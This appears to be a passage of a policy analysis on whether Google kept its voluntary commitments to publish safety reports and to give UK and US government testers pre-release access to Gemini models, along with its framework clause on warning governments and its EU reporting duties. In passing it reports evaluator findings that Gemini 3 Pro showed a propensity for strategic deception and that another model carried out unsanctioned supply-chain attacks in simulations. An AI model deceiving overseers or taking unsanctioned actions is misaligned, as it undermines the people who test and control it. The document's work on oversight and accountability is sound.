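A general account is of little use if Google will not confirm that it applies to its most powerful model, and reporters had asked Google about this in early April. Someone who read everything Google had published by June could not have found out whether any government had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is close to exactly what paragraph VIII was meant to make public. Confidentiality is not much of an excuse either, because the exception for risky or commercially sensitive information is in paragraph VII and does not extend to paragraph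 VIII, and Google named UK AISI in August when TIME asked.

So, on an ordinary reading, Google was in breach of paragraph VIII at least until 29 August. That day it partly remedied the breach by naming testers, but it did so through a spokesperson's reply to TIME, and the magazine's account doesn't cover what each tester examined or whether a US agency had access. The official statement was also easy to misread. Google DeepMind described checks by UK AISI as part of its "development process" and added that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception", although the institute had received the model only after release.

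One critic of the letter argued online that Google might not have broken any commitment, since its promise to report publicly set no deadline. After others pointed to paragraph VIII and the late access for UK AISI, the critic agreed that Google had on balance not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but doubted that these particular commitments mattered much.

### Other companies, and the response in Parliament

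Other AI companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the time of the letter, which looks worse than anything Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations and had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters in London were close by.

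Google responded publicly to the letter only through statements to the press. The passages that TIME and Nolan quoted do not address the letter's request for a timetable or a definition of deployment, and PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply.

The British government had already avoided saying whether Google had complied. In early July 2025, before the letter, an MP asked for ministers' assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary questions, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest safety framework. Parallel Parliament records that she had given the same answer days earlier, when asked whether ministers would talk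 to Google about compliance.

Miller wanted "real regulation" instead of company pledges. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, however, the press was reporting delays to the government's plans for AI regulation. The House of Commons science committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough, in a letter prompted by a different incident.

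In January 2026, a member asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As long as ministers take this position, the public will often have to learn from the companies whether the government has tested a model, and the Seoul commitments set no deadline for the companies to disclose it.

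## What Google has shared with the UK and US governments

A developer can give a government access to a model, the results of its own tests, or a warning that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Google has been giving the UK access to Gemini models for several years, though not always before release. In May 2026 it signed an agreement on early testing with the United States, but its promise to warn governments about dangerous capabilities is much narrower.

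### What a government can do with each

Test results are the easiest of these to share. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, gives the model's scores on hacking challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new ones that simulate an attack from start to finish. The report shows officials that the model's skills are growing quickly and that Google still puts it below the critical capability level for cyberattacks. But officials have to trust that Google chose suitable challenges and tried hard enough to elicit the model's best performance. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools than earlier models, including web search, and warned that their scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

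Government testers with access to the model can run their own tests, including secret ones that may draw on knowledge of weapons or past attacks they could not share with a company. How much they learn depends partly on which version they get. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Testers with both the public version and one without safeguards can measure how dangerous the underlying model is and how well the safeguards work.

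A company can warn the government about a model that the government has not tested. A warning is most useful when the company is using the model internally and has not announced it, because officials would not otherwise know to ask for access. Once warned, they could prepare hospitals or power companies for new kinds of attack.

Access before release is more useful than access afterwards because the company can fix a flaw, or delay the launch, before anyone outside can exploit it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as one of UK AISI's main services. Testing after launch still has some value because Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can tighten the safeguards, and the findings can inform work on the next model. But in the meantime people can misuse the model, and a company that has already launched a product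 has strong commercial reasons to keep it on sale.

### From Bletchley to Gemini 2.5 Pro

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI that November, was to test the models.

According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several countries and the companies developing frontier AI agreed on 2 November to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". This agreement went further than the policy Google DeepMind had published six days earlier.

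Other passages in the summary are less definite. In one, the companies agreed only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, with no mention of release. In another, the UK welcomed commitments from the companies present to let its new institute test their frontier models before deployment. The summary does not specify how long before release testers should get a model, or what should happen if they find something alarming. Some participants wanted governments to test models early in training, or require proof of safety before deployment. Several also thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

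UK AISI later reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before deployment. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, said the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test "our most capable models". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini. None of these accounts gives dates for particular models, so they are good evidence that UK AISI had access in the early years but weak evidence that it had access before release.

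Google told TIME that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. This did not clearly breach the Seoul commitments, but it is harder to reconcile with what was agreed at Bletchley.

Google seems to have fallen short of what its hosts thought it had agreed to. It could argue that the "next generation" meant only the models due in 2024, since the chair's summary expected considerably more powerful models that year. But the summary puts no such limit on the commitment to let UK AISI test models before deployment, and the UK would hardly have founded a permanent institute to test a single generation. The evidence that Google broke a promise is weaker because the wording comes from the chair's account of the talks, not from a document that Google signed.

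The late access also came at a bad time, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. UK AISI could not help Google fix any weaknesses in the model before its public release.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google did better with Gemini 3. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* includes a statement from Google DeepMind's leaders that they had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". The post appeared on the day of release, so UK AISI must have had some version of the model before then. The post does not mention how long the institute had it or whether it got a version without safeguards.

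It is much harder to find out what the institute learned. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro summarises outside tests in every area of risk, a clear improvement on the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For chemical and biological weapons, the testers found that the model could save trained people time but was of little use to others, and sometimes made them do worse. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Other testers found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this propensity could affect users in rare cases, but thought the model too poor at stealth to do severe harm.

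Google attributed all of these findings to "third party evaluator(s)", so it is unclear whether there was one tester or several. The launch post names UK AISI and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but readers cannot match any of them to a result. Some of the findings may be UK AISI's, in which case Google has published them in its own words and without attributing them to the institute. The outside testers worked on an earlier version of the model, which is hard to avoid if testing is to finish before release. Google checked that the final version was not materially more capable.

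A government tester has reasons to limit what it publishes. Detailed findings about weapons could help people who want to cause harm, and the public is only one of UK AISI's audiences. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings also inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two years of results to describe how frontier models in general are changing.

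However, the institute sometimes publishes findings about a named model. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why there is no comparable account of Gemini 3.

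It is unclear whether UK AISI had access to Gemini 4 Argon before its release. The contents list of Google's report on the model includes sections on outside testing and a section of about a page called "Working with Other Third Parties". None of the headings mentions a government body or shows whether Google published any government findings.

With Argon, "before release" could also mean before the cyber defenders got the model or before the public did. If UK AISI had received Argon in early October, it would have had the model before the public but after the defenders. A government worried about hacking would want to test the model before anyone outside Google had the unguarded version.

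Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) normally requires the company to assess a new frontier model against the critical levels before anyone outside Google gets access. Google may skip this assessment for a "low-risk" release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible people inside the company judge the remaining risk acceptable. That exception is sensible for a handful of safety testers, but it would be harder to defend for a programme in which organisations use a model with its hacking guardrails removed.

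### The memorandum of December 2025

The UK government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) on 11 December, three weeks after the release of Gemini 3. The agreement runs for 36 months, so it should last until late 2028. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed it.

Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two will also exchange more technical information on frontier AI's capabilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. This goes well beyond the October 2023 policy. Signs of faster progress are especially useful to a government because they may appear inside a company long before it releases a product.

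The memorandum does not define "priority" access, so UK AISI could get a model before other outside testers but after the public. The promise appears in a sentence about joint research on safety and security, so it may refer to access for researchers rather than for testing each model before launch. The memorandum sets no minimum number of days, does not list the models it covers, and does not require Google to report test results or critical capability levels. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", so Britain could not take Google to court for withholding a model.

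The memorandum still makes Google more accountable. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could say that the Seoul commitments did not require it to consult any particular government. If it now released a major model without offering it to UK AISI, it would have to explain why it had ignored a document that its chief executive signed. Google's compliance would be much easier to judge if the memorandum promised access a set number of days before each release.

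Under the same memorandum, Google will also explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its scientific tools. Isaac and Larter said the research with UK AISI covers ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on people's wellbeing and the economy. The company would share models, data and ideas, and the partners would publish joint reports.

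Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, raised the concern that UK AISI might not remain objective when testing its partner's models. William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not directly address this, but said the research was "a separate kind of relationship" from the company's other contacts with the institute, that it dealt with future questions rather than present models, and that the researchers would publish their results. The partnership would involve no payment.

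These answers help somewhat. Published research on, say, chatbots and mental health gives UK AISI little reason to be lenient in a test for biological weapons. The work on monitoring a model's reasoning is closer to testing, since Google may want to use the same methods to argue that its models are safe. The institute would then be judging techniques it had helped to develop.

UK AISI's dependence on voluntary access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than joint research. A tester that embarrasses a company may get the next model later or not at all, and this was true before the memorandum. Working closely with Google also helps, because researchers who understand how a model works can design better tests. The institute would protect its reputation more by publishing at least a short statement of its own after each major test than by avoiding joint research.

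### The agreement with the United States

There is less public record of Google sharing models with the United States, its home government under the Seoul commitments, than with the UK. The launch post for Gemini 3 named only the British testing institute.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they let the government evaluate models before public release and assess them again afterwards. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other parts of the government can take part. This matters particularly for nuclear weapons, because few people outside government know enough to judge a model's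 answers.

On paper, this agreement is better suited to testing than the British memorandum because it explicitly mentions evaluation before release. But NIST's announcement does not say that Google must submit every frontier model or wait for the results before launching one, and it does not promise that findings will be published. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. This total covers all the developers it works with, so it does not show how many Gemini models the agency had tested.

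An executive order in June 2026 called for another voluntary framework for government access to leading models before release. It is unclear what Google has submitted under either arrangement. Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September, was an obvious candidate for submission under both.

### When Google would warn a government

Access agreements help only with the models a company hands over. For other cases, Google says in section 5.2 of its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026) that it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and where sharing would help make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and Google's plans for reducing the risk,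 subject to confidentiality and security.

The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the clause in nearly the same words, with some added detail but the same conditions. Google decides whether a model meets each condition. The framework sets no deadline and does not identify the authorities. Google promises only to "aim" to share, even when all the conditions are met.

The word "unmitigated" narrows the clause most. The framework lets Google release a model that has reached a critical level once Google judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google would therefore consider the risk of any model it releases under its own rules mitigated, and the clause would not apply. It could apply if Google discovered after release that the safeguards didn't work, or if someone stole a dangerous model. It could also apply to a model still inside the company,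 where the framework does not require safeguards against customer misuse, but Google might then argue that a model nobody outside can use poses no material risk to the public.

According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons. Later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. When it is unsure, Google treats the level as possibly reached and adds safeguards. A government would surely want to know that a company was unsure whether its model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, but the clause applies only if Google concludes that the model "has reached" the level and that the risk is unmitigated.

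Google reportedly also could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached critical levels in biology and cybersecurity. The Argon report's table of contents has no heading on notifying governments, though the report might mention any such notice under "Working with Other Third Parties". Google's framework requires it to judge a model's safeguards adequate before a general release. If it did so for Argon, the clause did not oblige it to tell anyone.

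The framework also lets Google consider competitors when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. This may be reasonable for release decisions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to warn a government, which would want to know about dangerous capabilities even more if several companies had them.

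Google could send a short confidential notice whenever it could not rule out a critical level, with details to follow on request. This would address two reasons for keeping the clause narrow: sensitive details could leak, and officials might stop paying attention if companies reported every uncertain result. A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall but found that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The clause on warnings is an example, since an outsider could not know that Google had decided not to send one.

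### What Google owes the EU's AI Office

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models give their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these developers.

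The model report is normally due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. It covers the company's assessment of severe risks, its safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. Google has to send the report even if it is confident that the model is far below a critical capability level. The AI Office gets a fuller version than the public, much as the British government proposed in October 2023. Companies must also report serious incidents, with first reports due within two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm.
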